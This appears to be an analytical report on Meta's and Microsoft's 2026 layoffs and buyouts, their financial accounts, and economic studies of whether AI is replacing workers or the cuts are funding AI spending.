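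Meta's counteroffers often failed. Three engineers had offers from Anthropic, and Meta offered each of them over $1 million in shares to stay. Two refused, and the third accepted but left for Anthropic a month later, giving up the grant. Another engineer, whom Meta had moved into data labelling against their wishes, was ready to join Google for less pay. Google raised its offer in response to Meta's counteroffer, and the engineer left.

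The grants are expensive when they succeed. A $1 million grant over three years costs Meta about $333,000 a year. At the $400,000 per job assumed in the earlier estimate of savings, six such grants cost as much each year as five layoffs save. There is no public count of the grants, so we can't tell how much of the total saving Meta spent on them, but losing people it wanted to keep was one of the ways the layoffs hurt the company.

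The layoffs may not have caused all these resignations. Meta grants shares to employees years in advance, and its share price rose from about $200 in March 2022 and March 2023 to about $540 by August 2026. A $200,000 grant made at the lower price and spread over four years was originally worth $50,000 a year, but $135,000 a year at the August price. When that grant runs out, a new $200,000 grant at the August price pays $50,000 a year, which is $85,000 less. Some employees would have looked for another job at that point even if morale had been better.

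Orosz is also not neutral, since he encourages other companies to recruit from Meta. Engineers who are content there also have less reason to contact him. His evidence shows that Meta was trying hard to keep some senior people, even though it had just dismissed a tenth of its engineers, but not whether resignations were unusually high across the company.

One of his examples shows how layoffs can drive away people who keep their jobs. In the weeks before 20 May, an engineer who worked on AI infrastructure guessed that they had a 50% chance of being laid off, about five times the company-wide rate, and began looking for another job. The engineer was not laid off and, after getting a supportive new manager, turned down offers from Google and a startup. A month later, the startup improved its offer and the engineer left. By then the engineer expected another round of layoffs early in 2027, which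 Zuckerberg's assurance did not rule out.

In the United Kingdom, Meta dropped its plans to dismiss some staff. British employers have to notify staff who may be affected before a mass layoff, and Orosz confirmed that a good number of those notified at Meta learned a few weeks later that they were no longer at risk. By then they had started looking for work elsewhere.

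## July to December 2026: Microsoft cuts 4,800 jobs and offers buyouts to 60,000 people

On 6 July 2026, five days after the employees who took the spring buyout worked their last day, Microsoft said it was cutting around 4,800 jobs, about 2.1% of its global workforce. Coleman, the chief people officer, told staff that most of the changes were in the Xbox games business and the commercial organisation, which sells to other companies. She wrote that Microsoft had moved more than 4,000 employees into new roles over the past year, including 500 in July. That month it moved about one person for every ten whose jobs it cut, whereas in May Meta had moved almost as many people as it laid off.

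Business Insider had reported a few days earlier that cuts were coming and would reach sales and consulting teams. Nusca (2026), in *Microsoft may cut thousands more jobs in a bid to control costs*, relayed Business Insider's explanation that Microsoft was controlling costs while AI took a growing share of its budget. Investors also worried that AI could replace some of the software services that companies buy. Coleman wrote that Microsoft had to change because its customers' needs and its ways of making money were shifting, but did not mention the cost of AI.

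### What Microsoft was cutting

Xbox chief Asha Sharma announced about 1,600 job cuts and said another 1,600 would follow before the fiscal year ends in June 2027, according to GamingBolt's *Microsoft is Providing a “Voluntary Exit Offer” to Around 60,000 Employees*. Windows Central's *AI is changing how work gets done* reported that the "vast majority" of the 4,800 roles were in gaming, but 1,600 is a third of that total. Even if Microsoft's July total included the later Xbox cuts, gaming would account for only two-thirds.

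Microsoft was also handing over four game studios, including Double Fine and Ninja Theory, to new management. Coleman listed this separately from the eliminated roles. Employees who go with a studio leave Microsoft's headcount but may keep working on the same game.

Xbox's poor performance is enough to explain its job cuts, without AI as a cause. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift*, describes Xbox as a struggling unit that has hurt the company's results, and companies have long shrunk such businesses.

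AI had more to do with the commercial cuts. A week earlier Microsoft had announced its Frontier Company, which places engineers with customers to help them use new technology, and Coleman wrote that the July changes built on it. Microsoft has changed what it sells and wants different people to sell it. A salesperson who is good at negotiating software licences may lose her job because customers now want an engineer who can set up AI agents for them, not because an AI system can do her negotiating.

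### "Not being replaced by AI"

Coleman wrote that "the roles eliminated today are not being replaced by AI". She went on to say that AI was changing how people worked and that some everyday tasks "can now be automated". Both statements can be true, because a role consists of many tasks.

Suppose ten accountants each spend a tenth of the week preparing a report, and an AI tool takes over that task. The tool saves the equivalent of one full-time job, so their manager lets one accountant go. AI can't do the other nine-tenths of that accountant's work, so the manager could honestly say that AI had not replaced her. But the team can manage with nine people only because of AI. Coleman's sentence does not clearly rule out a case like this, and it does not address the funding explanation.

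To check her statement, we would need to know what happened to the work. Imagine that 20 consultants used to move 40 customers' databases to Azure each year, and that Microsoft cuts five of them:

- If the remaining 15 complete 30 moves, some of the work has disappeared with the jobs, and Coleman is right.
- If customers still get 40 moves because an outside firm now handles ten, she is right again, since other people are doing the work.
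- If the 15 complete all 40 because an AI agent converts the data, her statement is misleading at best.
- If they complete all 40 without any new tools, the team was probably too big before.

Microsoft could use its project records to find out whether AI had taken over the laid-off consultants' work. Outsiders must rely on weaker evidence, such as job titles in state layoff notices and Microsoft's job advertisements. If Microsoft soon advertised for the same kinds of consultant, AI had probably not taken over their work. If it didn't, it might have automated the work or stopped doing it. Internal planning documents would be more useful. The ones Reuters obtained from Meta are a large part of why the replacement explanation has more support there.

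Coleman's denial is therefore easy to believe for Xbox but hard to check for the commercial organisation. It also covers only the roles eliminated "today". In the same post, she warned that "there will be more changes ahead" and that other parts of the business would need to make similar ones.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, expected much more from AI. According to Windows Central, he predicted that it would replace white-collar jobs within 12 to 18 months. Nusca writes that he predicted it would automate nearly all professional tasks by the end of summer 2027. The two versions differ in the same way as Coleman's two statements, because automating most of a job's tasks does not always eliminate the job. In either version Suleyman was making a prediction, so he and Coleman could both be right.

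### How many layoffs the retirements prevented

Coleman described the spring retirement programme, which more than 30% of eligible employees had accepted, as one way Microsoft was trying to "reduce the need for job eliminations". She had told GeekWire that it made the July round smaller, and Windows Central and Millward repeat the claim, but none of them says by how much.

If each of the 2,600 to 3,000 buyout departures prevented one layoff, Microsoft would have cut 7,400 to 7,800 jobs in July without the buyouts, up to 3.5% of its workforce. Microsoft had time to adjust its plans, since employees had to decide on the buyout by 8 June, four weeks before the layoffs.

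The real effect was probably smaller. Business Insider expected Microsoft to cut jobs in sales, among other areas, but employees on sales incentive plans could not take the spring offer. Retirements among engineers could have prevented many layoffs in engineering but hardly any in sales. Microsoft may also have filled some of the retirees' jobs.

### The October offer

Coleman announced the Voluntary Exit Offer on 26 October in a post titled *Introducing a Voluntary Exit Offer*, much of which appears in Windows Central's *Microsoft extends voluntary exit program to 60,000 employees*. The offer was for people "who may be considering a future outside the company", and would give participating teams another way to adapt to changing needs. Employees in Canada, India, the United Kingdom and the United States could apply if they were at level 70 or below on Microsoft's internal scale and their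 part of the company was participating. Anyone who accepted would leave on 31 December.

Microsoft confirmed that about 60,000 employees were eligible for buyouts, or 27% of the 223,000 it had in June. Level 70 includes general managers and some vice presidents, but not corporate vice presidents, and performance did not affect eligibility, according to Stan's *Microsoft offers buyouts to 60,000 employees, about a quarter of its staff* (2026). Earlier in the year, Microsoft had separately let weak performers choose between 16 weeks' pay and a formal improvement plan, according to Output Lag's *Xbox staff are among 60,000 Microsoft employees offered a buyout* (2026).

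The most detailed account of the US terms comes from Avier Advisors, a financial planning firm quoted by Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft staff have until 9 December to decide on exit offer*. The October payment and share terms below are Avier's:

| | Spring: Voluntary Retirement Program | October: Voluntary Exit Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | United States | Canada, India, United Kingdom, United States |
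| People eligible | About 8,750 | About 60,000 |
| Age and service | Must total at least 70 | No requirement |
| Highest level | 67 (senior director) | 70 (some vice presidents) |
| Teams | Any, except staff on sales incentive plans | Only those whose leaders chose to take part |
| US cash payment | 8 to 39 weeks' base pay | 8 to 39 weeks' base pay |
| US health insurance | Up to five years, the first paid by Microsoft | A shorter fixed period |
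| Further vesting of shares (US) | 6 or 12 months, longer for some veterans | 12 months |
| Last day | 1 July | 31 December |
| Share accepting | More than 30% | Under 5% expected |

A Microsoft spokesperson said the spring terms were more generous, according to OPB's *Microsoft offers voluntary buyouts to a quarter of its workforce* (2026), but the cash payments don't clearly show this. Avier gives the October rate as two weeks' pay for every six months of service, a rate only directors received in the spring. Someone below director level with ten years at Microsoft would have received 20 weeks' pay under the spring formula. At Avier's rate, they would get the maximum of 39 weeks' pay and more months of vesting. However, the company told GeekWire that the payment also depends on level, so Avier's rate may apply only to senior staff.

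If Avier's rate applies to everyone, the spring offer was better mainly because of the health insurance and because some veterans kept all their unvested shares. Those benefits are worth most to people near retirement. The October offer also barred anyone who accepted it from returning to Microsoft for two years, which matters more to younger employees.

### Which teams Microsoft included

Microsoft has not published a list of participating teams. A Reuters source cited by John said the offer covered AI experiences, Copilot, finance, human resources, Xbox, and Windows and Devices, but not marketing, commercial business or security. According to Stan, The Verge's sources added CoreAI to the teams included and quantum computing to those excluded. A spokesperson said some data centre, sales and marketing employees were ineligible, which suggests that others in those areas may have received the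 offer.

Microsoft let the head of each organisation decide whether to offer buyouts. The offers included people building Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, even though it is one of the company's most important products. A manager might want to replace some Copilot engineers with people who have different skills, or might expect hardly anyone to accept.

The replacement explanation fits only parts of this list. Finance and human resources involve a lot of routine office work, and AI tools write a growing share of software, so even Copilot's programmers could be vulnerable. But Microsoft left out marketing, which produces large amounts of text and images that AI can generate. If managers had chosen teams by how much of their work AI could do, they would probably have included it.

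The exclusions are easier to explain by what Microsoft needed that autumn. It was expanding its data centres as fast as it could, and customers wanted more computing power than it could supply. It had good reason not to lose security engineers at random, and it had just reorganised the commercial business. This fits the funding explanation and ordinary management equally well, since any company protects the teams it relies on for growth. The spokesperson told OPB that AI was not driving the buyouts, and Coleman did not mention AI in her October post.

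The list would be weak evidence even if it were complete, because employees decide whether to accept a buyout and Microsoft does not know which jobs it will lose.

### 3,000 people or 18,000

A spokesperson told John that similar programmes at other companies had a take-up of 3% to 5%, and that Microsoft expected less than 5%. Millward instead applied the rate from the spring. The results are far apart:

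| Share accepting | People leaving | Share of Microsoft's workforce |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,800 | 0.8% |
| 5% | 3,000 | 1.3% |
| 30% (the spring rate) | 18,000 | 8.1% |

The spring acceptance rate is a poor guide to how many people will take the new offer, because Microsoft had chosen people who were likely to accept. Many were old enough to retire or had worked there for decades and built up savings. For an American of 62, five years of access to health insurance could cover the gap until Medicare begins at 65. A 30-year-old programmer in Hyderabad or London has no use for that and needs another job, so the payment only gives her time to find one.

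The employees most willing to take a buyout also left in the spring. About 6,000 turned down the spring offer, and any of them who qualified again in October were offered less health cover. Some may have changed their minds after the July layoffs, but as a group they had already shown that they preferred to stay.

Employees who fear a layoff also have little reason to volunteer, because the October package only matches Microsoft's standard severance. Suppose an Xbox designer thinks she has a 30% chance of losing her job next June. If she accepts the offer, she leaves on 31 December with standard severance. If she stays, she has a 70% chance of keeping her job, and if Microsoft lays her off in June, she gets roughly the same severance plus another six months' salary. Unless she expects Microsoft to reduce its severance or already has another job waiting, she is better off staying.

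The offer therefore mainly attracts people who already wanted to leave. It is plausible that few will accept, but as in the spring, some of the money will go to people who would soon have left without it. If 4% of the 60,000 would have resigned during 2027 anyway, that is 2,400 people, nearly as many as Microsoft expects to accept. The offer could then reduce the workforce for a few months but make little difference by the end of 2027.

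Microsoft's forecast could still be too low. The 3% to 5% comes from companies that the spokesperson did not name, whose offers may have been worse or whose staff may have felt more secure. Chief financial officer Amy Hood also wrote to employees that "very few people" would leave, given the growth opportunities at Microsoft, though she had reason to say this to staff she hoped to keep. But Coleman had described the spring take-up as in line with expectations, so Microsoft seems to have predicted that one reasonably well.

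In early December, it was still unknown how many employees would accept the buyout. Most reports in October gave the first week of December as the deadline, but Avier's timeline gives 11:59 p.m. Pacific time on 9 December. Employees then have seven days to change their minds, so Microsoft cannot have a final number before 16 December. On 4 December, *Microsoft offers exit packages to 60,000 employees* (Devadasan, 2026) reported only that the company still expected fewer than 3,000 to accept.

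### Whether more layoffs will follow

Windows Central asked in October whether layoffs would follow the offer, as they had followed the spring buyout. Microsoft has said the programme does not replace layoffs and that they remain possible, according to Output Lag. Layoffs had never stopped at Xbox, which had made a further round of 268 cuts by late October, GamingBolt reports, with most of Sharma's second 1,600 cuts apparently still to come.

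Xbox is also where volunteers could help their colleagues most, because Microsoft has already said roughly how many jobs it intends to cut there. If 100 Xbox employees accept the offer and Sharma does not refill their jobs, she could lay off 100 fewer people. In finance or human resources, where Microsoft has announced no target, nobody can tell whether a volunteer has prevented a layoff or just created a vacancy.

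### What economists and analysts made of it

Joseph Phillips, the Seattle University economist, told John that he did not see the offer as a plan for major downsizing, mainly because Microsoft had kept hiring while it laid people off. The workforce was about 228,000 in 2024 and is now closer to 220,000, he said, although Microsoft announced about 20,000 layoffs in between.

His figures need a small adjustment, because the June 2026 count of 223,000 came before the July layoffs. Taking only the 15,000 or so layoffs of 2025:

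228,000 − 15,000 = 213,000

223,000 − 213,000 = 10,000

Over those two years, Microsoft must have hired about 10,000 more people than it lost in other ways, such as resignations. This supports Phillips's view. It is also some evidence against the idea that AI had reduced Microsoft's general need for staff by mid-2026, though the company may have hired people for different jobs from the ones it cut. Devadasan reports that Phillips saw the October offer as an adjustment to changing business priorities.

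Microsoft's next headcount should be lower. If 5% of those offered buyouts in October accept, the buyouts, the July layoffs and the spring retirements would together remove as many as 10,800 people, almost 5% of the June workforce. Even if Microsoft otherwise kept adding 5,000 people a year, its average over the previous two years, headcount would fall by nearly 6,000. In April, Hood had forecast a decline. Phillips is probably right that the October offer alone is too small to count as downsizing, but it is the third reduction in six months.

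John also reports that some economists see the offer as part of a shift in the technology industry towards fewer workers and more equipment. At Microsoft, nearly all of that shift so far has come from higher spending on equipment. Its spending on property and equipment rose from $64.6 billion in fiscal 2025 to $115.9 billion in fiscal 2026, or from about $283,000 to $520,000 per employee. If Microsoft had kept all 228,000 employees, it would still have spent $508,000 per employee in fiscal 2026.

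Microsoft rents much of its computing power to customers, so this equipment does not necessarily replace Microsoft's own workers the way a factory's welding robot replaces a welder. A new data centre may do work for a bank in Frankfurt and have no effect on how many accountants Microsoft needs.

Analysts at the investment bank KeyBanc, whose report Millward cites, thought Microsoft was trying to protect its profit margins as infrastructure costs rose. Output Lag called the buyout the clearest sign yet of where the money for AI was coming from. But 3,000 departures would save at most what the spring buyout did, roughly $1.2 billion a year, and probably less, because employees in India usually earn much less. Even $1.2 billion is under 1% of what Microsoft planned to invest in 2026, and on annual revenue of about $330 billion it would raise the profit margin by less than half a percentage point.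 The saving could therefore help protect margins slightly, but it is too small to be a major source of money for AI.

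## October 2026: what the companies' accounts show

On 21 October 2026, Meta published its results for July to September, the first full quarter after the layoffs. Revenue rose 26% to $64.6 billion, according to Meta (2026), but costs rose 68% to $51.6 billion. The operating margin, the share of revenue left after those costs, fell from 40% to 20%.

AI accounts for only part of the fall, because almost half of the 68% rise in costs had nothing to do with it. In August Meta settled with 52 attorneys general from US states, territories and the District of Columbia over social media's effect on teenagers' mental health. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Operating Margin Halves as Costs Outpace Revenue Growth* (2026) reports from the company's filing that the settlement added $9.89 billion to the quarter's costs. Hutchinson's *Meta adds users and revenue as AI costs climb* (2026) attributes the rise to capital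 expenditures, but Meta charges those against profit only gradually, as depreciation.

| July to September | 2025 | 2026 | 2026 without the settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $51.2 billion | $64.6 billion | $64.6 billion |
| Costs and expenses | $30.7 billion | $51.6 billion | $41.7 billion |
| Operating income | $20.5 billion | $13.0 billion | $22.9 billion |
| Operating margin | 40% | 20% | 35% |

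Without the settlement, costs would have risen 36%, about the same as in the first quarter. The margin fell by 20 percentage points, about 15 of them because of the settlement and the other five because of AI and everything else.

Meta agreed to the settlement four months after it announced the layoffs, so the charge is a poor explanation for them. By the earlier estimate, cutting 14,000 jobs, including the 6,000 open roles, saves about $5.6 billion a year, so the charge equals almost two years of savings. *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that, hours before the results came out, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay another $25 billion over the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Meta plans to appeal.

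### The other $11 billion of new costs

Excluding the settlement, the increase was $11.0 billion. Besides legal costs, Meta attributed the rise mainly to infrastructure, cloud services from other companies and "third-party AI token costs", which are fees for using other companies' AI models.

Depreciation probably accounts for less than half of the $11.0 billion. In the first quarter it was $2.1 billion higher than a year earlier. Even if that gap had doubled by the third quarter, it would be only $4.2 billion. Much of the rest presumably went on renting computing power, running data centres and buying tokens, though pay may have risen too.

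The layoffs should show up in Meta's pay costs. In October 2025 Meta forecast that pay would be the second-largest cause of cost growth in 2026. On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief financial officer Susan Li named pay first among the causes of that quarter's cost increase. She said that pay excluding severance had grown because Meta had hired technical staff, particularly in AI. For the third quarter, EconoTimes does not list pay among the main causes of cost growth.

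This could mean that the layoffs had begun to reduce the wage bill, but there is another possible reason. Meta launched its superintelligence lab in the summer of 2025 and hired many of its most expensive researchers around then. By the third quarter of 2026, their pay was in both years' figures, so it added less to the year-over-year increase.

The savings were small. If each job cost $400,000 a year, laying off 8,000 people would save $800 million in a full quarter, or 1.2% of Meta's third-quarter revenue. Many of them formally left in July or August, so Meta may have saved only half that amount. Without the layoffs, its margin excluding the settlement might have been just under 35% instead of just over.

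Meta recorded $1.18 billion in severance costs in the second quarter, or about $147,500 per person. The earlier estimate was $550 million to $940 million in total. At savings of $3.2 billion a year, Meta would need about four and a half months to recover the severance costs. If the average person left the payroll in mid-August, it would break even around the end of December. The layoffs would then have added almost nothing to its 2026 profit, and any net saving this year would come from the roles it left unfilled.

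Meta's June headcount of 75,472 still included the 8,000 laid-off employees, and Li expected most of them to drop out of the count by 30 September. Once they have all gone, Meta will have about 67,500 employees if its other hiring and departures balance, almost exactly the size it had shrunk to by the end of 2023.

### Meta's profit forecast

Meta now expects total expenses of $175 billion to $179 billion for 2026. Subtracting the settlement and the $2.4 billion in legal charges from the second quarter gives:

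$175 billion − $12.3 billion = $162.7 billion

$179 billion − $12.3 billion = $166.7 billion

In January Meta forecast costs of $162 billion to $169 billion. Apart from these legal charges, it has therefore kept to that plan, despite buying more equipment than it expected and paying severance. This fits the version of the funding explanation in which Meta cut jobs to limit the effect of AI spending on its profit. But the January forecast may already have included the savings from the job cuts, and much of the cost of the extra equipment will reduce profit only in 2027 and later.

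Meta promised investors that its 2026 operating income would exceed the $83.3 billion it earned in 2025, and repeated the promise in July. Its latest forecasts imply that it will fall short. It expects fourth-quarter revenue of $73 billion to $76 billion, which would bring the year's total to between $254.7 billion and $257.7 billion. After expenses, that leaves operating income of $75.7 billion to $82.7 billion. Without the August settlement, the range would be $85.6 billion to $92.6 billion, and Meta would have kept its promise, probably even without the layoffs.

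### Capital spending has outgrown the savings

The settlement affects cash much less, because Meta will pay it over about a decade. Free cash flow fell to −$2.1 billion in the third quarter from $10.6 billion a year earlier, mainly because of spending on AI infrastructure. Meta's operations generated about $2.8 billion more cash than in the same quarter of 2025, but its capital expenditure rose by $15.5 billion, to $34.9 billion.

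Meta also raised the bottom of its capex forecast for 2026 again. Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026) gives the new range as $135 billion to $145 billion. On the day of the April memo it was $115 billion to $135 billion:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Rise in the midpoint of the 2026 capex forecast since 23 April | $15 billion |
| Estimated yearly saving on 14,000 jobs | $5.6 billion |
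| Part of that saving that adds to free cash flow | $2.8 billion |

The increase alone is nearly three times the yearly saving and more than five times the part of that saving that helps free cash flow. In April, Meta already planned to spend far more than the job cuts could cover, and the difference has since grown.

Meta left more than a third of the year's spending to the last quarter. In the third quarter it spent $6 billion less than the $41 billion investors had expected, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). It spent $85.8 billion in the first nine months, so it has to spend between $49 billion and $59 billion in the last three to meet its forecast. At that rate, a full year's $2.8 billion would cover about five days of spending.

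Meta is looking for other ways to fund its AI spending. In July it announced a venture with the investment firm BlackRock to develop a large data centre in El Paso, Texas, and Li said the company was using more debt. It plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027, which it could use to fund investments and acquisitions and to pay employees. Gerut reports that Meta will also move investment from Reality Labs to AI. Zuckerberg told investors in July that other companies were offering to buy Meta's computing power at "a significant premium over what we paid for it", so Meta could recover some of the cost by renting out its servers.

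Meta has not given a capex figure for 2027. Li said in July that the company aimed to have as much computing capacity as possible in 2026 and 2027. In October it said only that high investment would continue after 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth as Free Cash Flow Swings to* (2026).

### Microsoft's revenue per employee

Microsoft publishes its headcount once a year, so the July layoffs, most of the spring retirements and the Voluntary Exit Offer will not be reflected until mid-2027. The June 2026 count of 223,000 was 5,000 lower than a year earlier.

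At $400,000 per job, 5,000 fewer employees would save Microsoft $2 billion a year. Its spending on property and equipment rose by $51.3 billion in fiscal 2026. As at Meta, the savings from having fewer employees would be much smaller than the increase in spending.

The investment bank KeyBanc puts Microsoft's revenue per employee at $1.5 million, up from $1.1 million. The higher figure agrees with Microsoft's revenue of about $330 billion for fiscal 2026:

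$330 billion ÷ 223,000 = $1.48 million

The lower revenue-per-employee figure matches fiscal 2024, when Microsoft had revenue of $245 billion and 228,000 employees. The rise took about two years, and hardly any of it came from having fewer employees. If Microsoft had kept all 228,000, its revenue per employee would still have reached $1.45 million.

Some employees may be getting through a third more work, perhaps with AI's help, but the rise in revenue per employee doesn't show that, because revenue also depends on what a company sells and at what price. When Microsoft rents out the servers in a new data centre, its revenue can rise by hundreds of millions of dollars while it hires relatively few people and its programmers work exactly as before.

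At Meta, prices did much of the work. In the third quarter it showed 10% more advertisements than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each:

1.10 × 1.14 = 1.25

Those two changes explain almost all of the 26% growth in Meta's advertising revenue. AI probably contributed, since the company says its AI systems keep people on its apps for longer and make the advertising work better. But the AI that chooses advertisements replaced less effective software, not Meta employees.

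Layoffs also raise revenue per employee automatically. Meta's revenue in the second quarter was about $806,000 per employee. Excluding the 8,000 departing employees, it was $901,000, or 12% more, on the same revenue. The figure would also rise if a company replaced its own technicians with an outside firm, because the company's headcount excludes the firm's employees.

AI could replace people without raising revenue per employee. Suppose a translation business has ten employees and revenue of $1 million. It cuts two jobs because an AI tool lets the other eight people do all the work, and competition forces it to lower its prices by a fifth. Revenue falls to $800,000, which is still $100,000 per employee.

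### What the accounts can and cannot test

The funding explanation is partly a claim about money, so it can be checked against Meta's accounts. Lower investment or a higher profit margin after the job cuts would have counted against it. Instead, Meta raised its capex forecast three times after the memo, and its costs apart from the settlement grew faster than its revenue. By Riemer and Peter's test, then, Meta did not just keep the savings as profit.

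This evidence supports the funding explanation fairly well, but it would look the same if Meta had cut jobs because it thought it was overstaffed and had separately decided to buy more servers. The savings could equally have gone toward payments to the attorneys general.

The accounts are much less useful for testing the replacement explanation, because they record what a company paid for, not who or what did the work. Token costs come closest to showing this, because they are a direct payment for work by AI. For example, a manager with ten engineers who cost $400,000 each might dismiss one and spend the $400,000 on tokens for the other nine, about $44,000 each. The team would still cost $4 million, but pay would fall by $400,000, or a tenth, and token costs would rise by the same amount, which would look like replacement.

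The accounts would be identical in three different cases. The nine remaining employees in that team may be finishing everything the ten used to finish, because AI agents write the code that the tenth would have written. They may have dropped a project and be using the tokens to try out new ideas. Or they may be using tokens only to improve their usage statistics.

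## What studies of 2026 say about AI and job cuts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that US employers announce. In the first quarter of 2026, before Meta's and Microsoft's April announcements, it counted 52,050 at technology companies, 40% more than a year earlier. Blumenfeld (2026) reports in *Challenger Report* that the technology total from January through November reached 178,450, up 16% from the same months of 2025. Meta's 8,000 layoffs and Microsoft's 4,800 July cuts would make up about 7% of that total if Challenger counted all of them, including those abroad.

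Employers across all industries announced 692,510 job cuts in the first eleven months of the year, 41% fewer than a year earlier. Government accounted for more than half of that drop, but announced cuts rose in only nine of the 30 industries that Challenger tracks.

### What employers call an AI layoff

In November employers blamed AI for 20,992 job cuts, 28% of the month's total, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese summary of Challenger's report. They have attributed 142,393 cuts to AI so far this year, 21% of all cuts and up 160% from the same months of 2025. Challenger began tracking AI as a separate reason in 2023, and two-thirds of the cuts attributed to it since then have come in 2026.

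These numbers record the reason an employer gave, not whether an AI system now does the work. Somebody sorting announcements by stated reason could have put Meta's 8,000 layoffs under cost cutting after Gale's April memo and under AI a week later, when Zuckerberg blamed the cost of AI infrastructure. A company that dismissed 8,000 people because software had taken over their jobs would get the same AI label, so the count doesn't distinguish layoffs that help fund AI from layoffs in which AI replaces workers. It also includes employers that use AI as an excuse, with no way to tell them from honest ones.

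The monthly count also varies too much to track what AI can do. November's figure was more than 16 times October's, and AI's ability to do office work did not grow nearly that much in a month. A few large announcements can cause such a jump. Procter & Gamble, which makes household goods, said in November that it planned to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, and 中财网 reports that it will do so through automation. Employers in Ohio, where the company has its headquarters, announced 15,790 cuts that month, compared with 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble's plan for the next four years may therefore account for much of the apparent surge in AI layoffs.

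AI was already the most common reason employers gave for job cuts in March, accounting for 15,341 cuts, according to Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, thinks the kinds of employers citing AI changed in November. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes him as saying that consumer goods makers and insurers were now tying AI to "long-term plans for how the work gets done." Because such plans are forecasts, even the employers in this count who are honest about their reasons may be cutting jobs for gains they have yet to see.

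An employer's stated reason for job cuts is more useful as evidence when it is specific. Challenger and Lightcast, a labour-market data company, say that a plan must name the work AI changes, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), whose title gives an earlier count. If an insurer announces that an AI system now reads the 40,000 claims a month that 50 clerks used to read, outsiders can check whether the system reads that many claims and whether the clerks still do that work. Neither Gale's memo nor Coleman's July message was that specific.

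### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records, which don't depend on what executives choose to say. The records come from the payroll company ADP and cover a fixed set of US firms that together had between 3.5 and 5 million employees. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect, and compares the two most exposed groups with the other three.

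In the exposed occupations, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell about 11% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the less exposed ones, employment of the same age group grew about 10%. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, every 100 would have become 110, but only 89 remained:

89 ÷ 110 = 0.81

The gap is 19%, up from 15% a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the economists found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

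The gap somewhat supports the replacement explanation, because it is largest in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them. Where people use AI to help them do the task themselves, employment is flat or rising. A company that cut jobs only to pay for data centres would have no obvious reason to distinguish between these two kinds of occupation.

But the gap comes mainly from hiring fewer young people, not from more departures. It therefore resembles Meta's 6,000 closed roles more than its 8,000 layoffs, and has little in common with Microsoft's spring buyout, which hardly anyone under 45 could take.

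The main weakness is that exposed occupations may differ from others in ways unrelated to AI. According to a review by Brookings, a US research institute, two other 2026 papers found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and that the timing fits rising interest rates better than AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reasonably answer that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and that it remains when they control for exposure to interest rates or leave out technology firms. But they accept that it shrinks when they account for education and is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. They present their results as early indicators and do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

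### Programmers of all ages

In *AI and Coder Employment*, Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) studied coders, the occupation that matters most for Meta and Microsoft. They used a monthly survey of US households to count people in jobs that involve a lot of programming, who make up about 3.7% of American workers. The number of coders grew by about 4.9% a year before ChatGPT's release and by about 1% a year afterwards.

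Some of that slowdown could have happened because the industries that employ coders were growing more slowly. To allow for this, Crane and Soto estimated how many coders there would have been if coder employment had grown as fast as the rest of each industry. For example, if an industry has 100,000 coders and the number of other employees grows by 10%, we would expect 110,000 coders. If there are only 107,000, something has reduced the demand for coders in particular. After this correction, coder employment was growing about three percentage points a year more slowly than before ChatGPT.

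The number of coders was still rising, though substantially more slowly. This gives little support to the idea that AI had already made many programmers unnecessary when Meta was planning its layoffs.

The weakness of this method is that it compares coder employment before and after a single date. Coder employment would follow a similar path if companies hired too many programmers during the pandemic and then slowed hiring because they had enough. Correcting for industry growth would not remove this effect, because companies would have over-hired coders in particular. When Crane and Soto leave out 2022 and 2023, they still find a slowdown of 3.3 points without that correction. This makes over-hiring less convincing as a full explanation but doesn't rule it out. For software jobs, it is therefore hard to distinguish replacement by AI from ordinary cost cutting using employment data.

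### Firms that use AI

Neither of these studies identifies which employers were using AI. Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, did so using an official Danish survey that asks firms about their AI use. They matched the answers to monthly wage records and followed firms that first used AI in 2023. They compared each firm with its own earlier growth, then with firms that had not adopted AI. By late 2025, adopters had fallen 11% further behind their earlier growth path than non-adopters had.

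All of that gap came from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees, and it again resulted from less hiring, not layoffs. The economists found no gap among larger adopters. This makes it hard to use the study to explain job cuts at a company with 78,000 employees, though the firms in it adopted AI in 2023, before coding agents were very useful.

Kharazian (2026), in *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs*, reports that firms that spent heavily on AI increased their headcount by about 10% in the two years after adopting it, while those that spent little had no significant change. For the study, Ramp, which provides payment cards and spending software to businesses, linked its spending data to workforce records for more than 21,000 US firms.

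The headline is overstated, because the firms that adopted AI were already growing faster and were more likely to have venture capital. A startup that has just raised $20 million may buy AI tools and hire ten people in the same month without either decision causing the other. The Danish study could have the opposite problem, since a firm that expects a difficult year may adopt AI to save money and would have hired less anyway.

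In a survey by the Atlanta Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank, US executives said AI had affected employment little so far and expected it to lower their headcount by 1.2% over the next three years. Meta announced a cut eight times as large, as a share of its workforce, in one memo. However, *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that larger companies expected AI to reduce their headcount, while smaller ones expected modest growth. Meta could be an extreme case of what other large companies intend to do.

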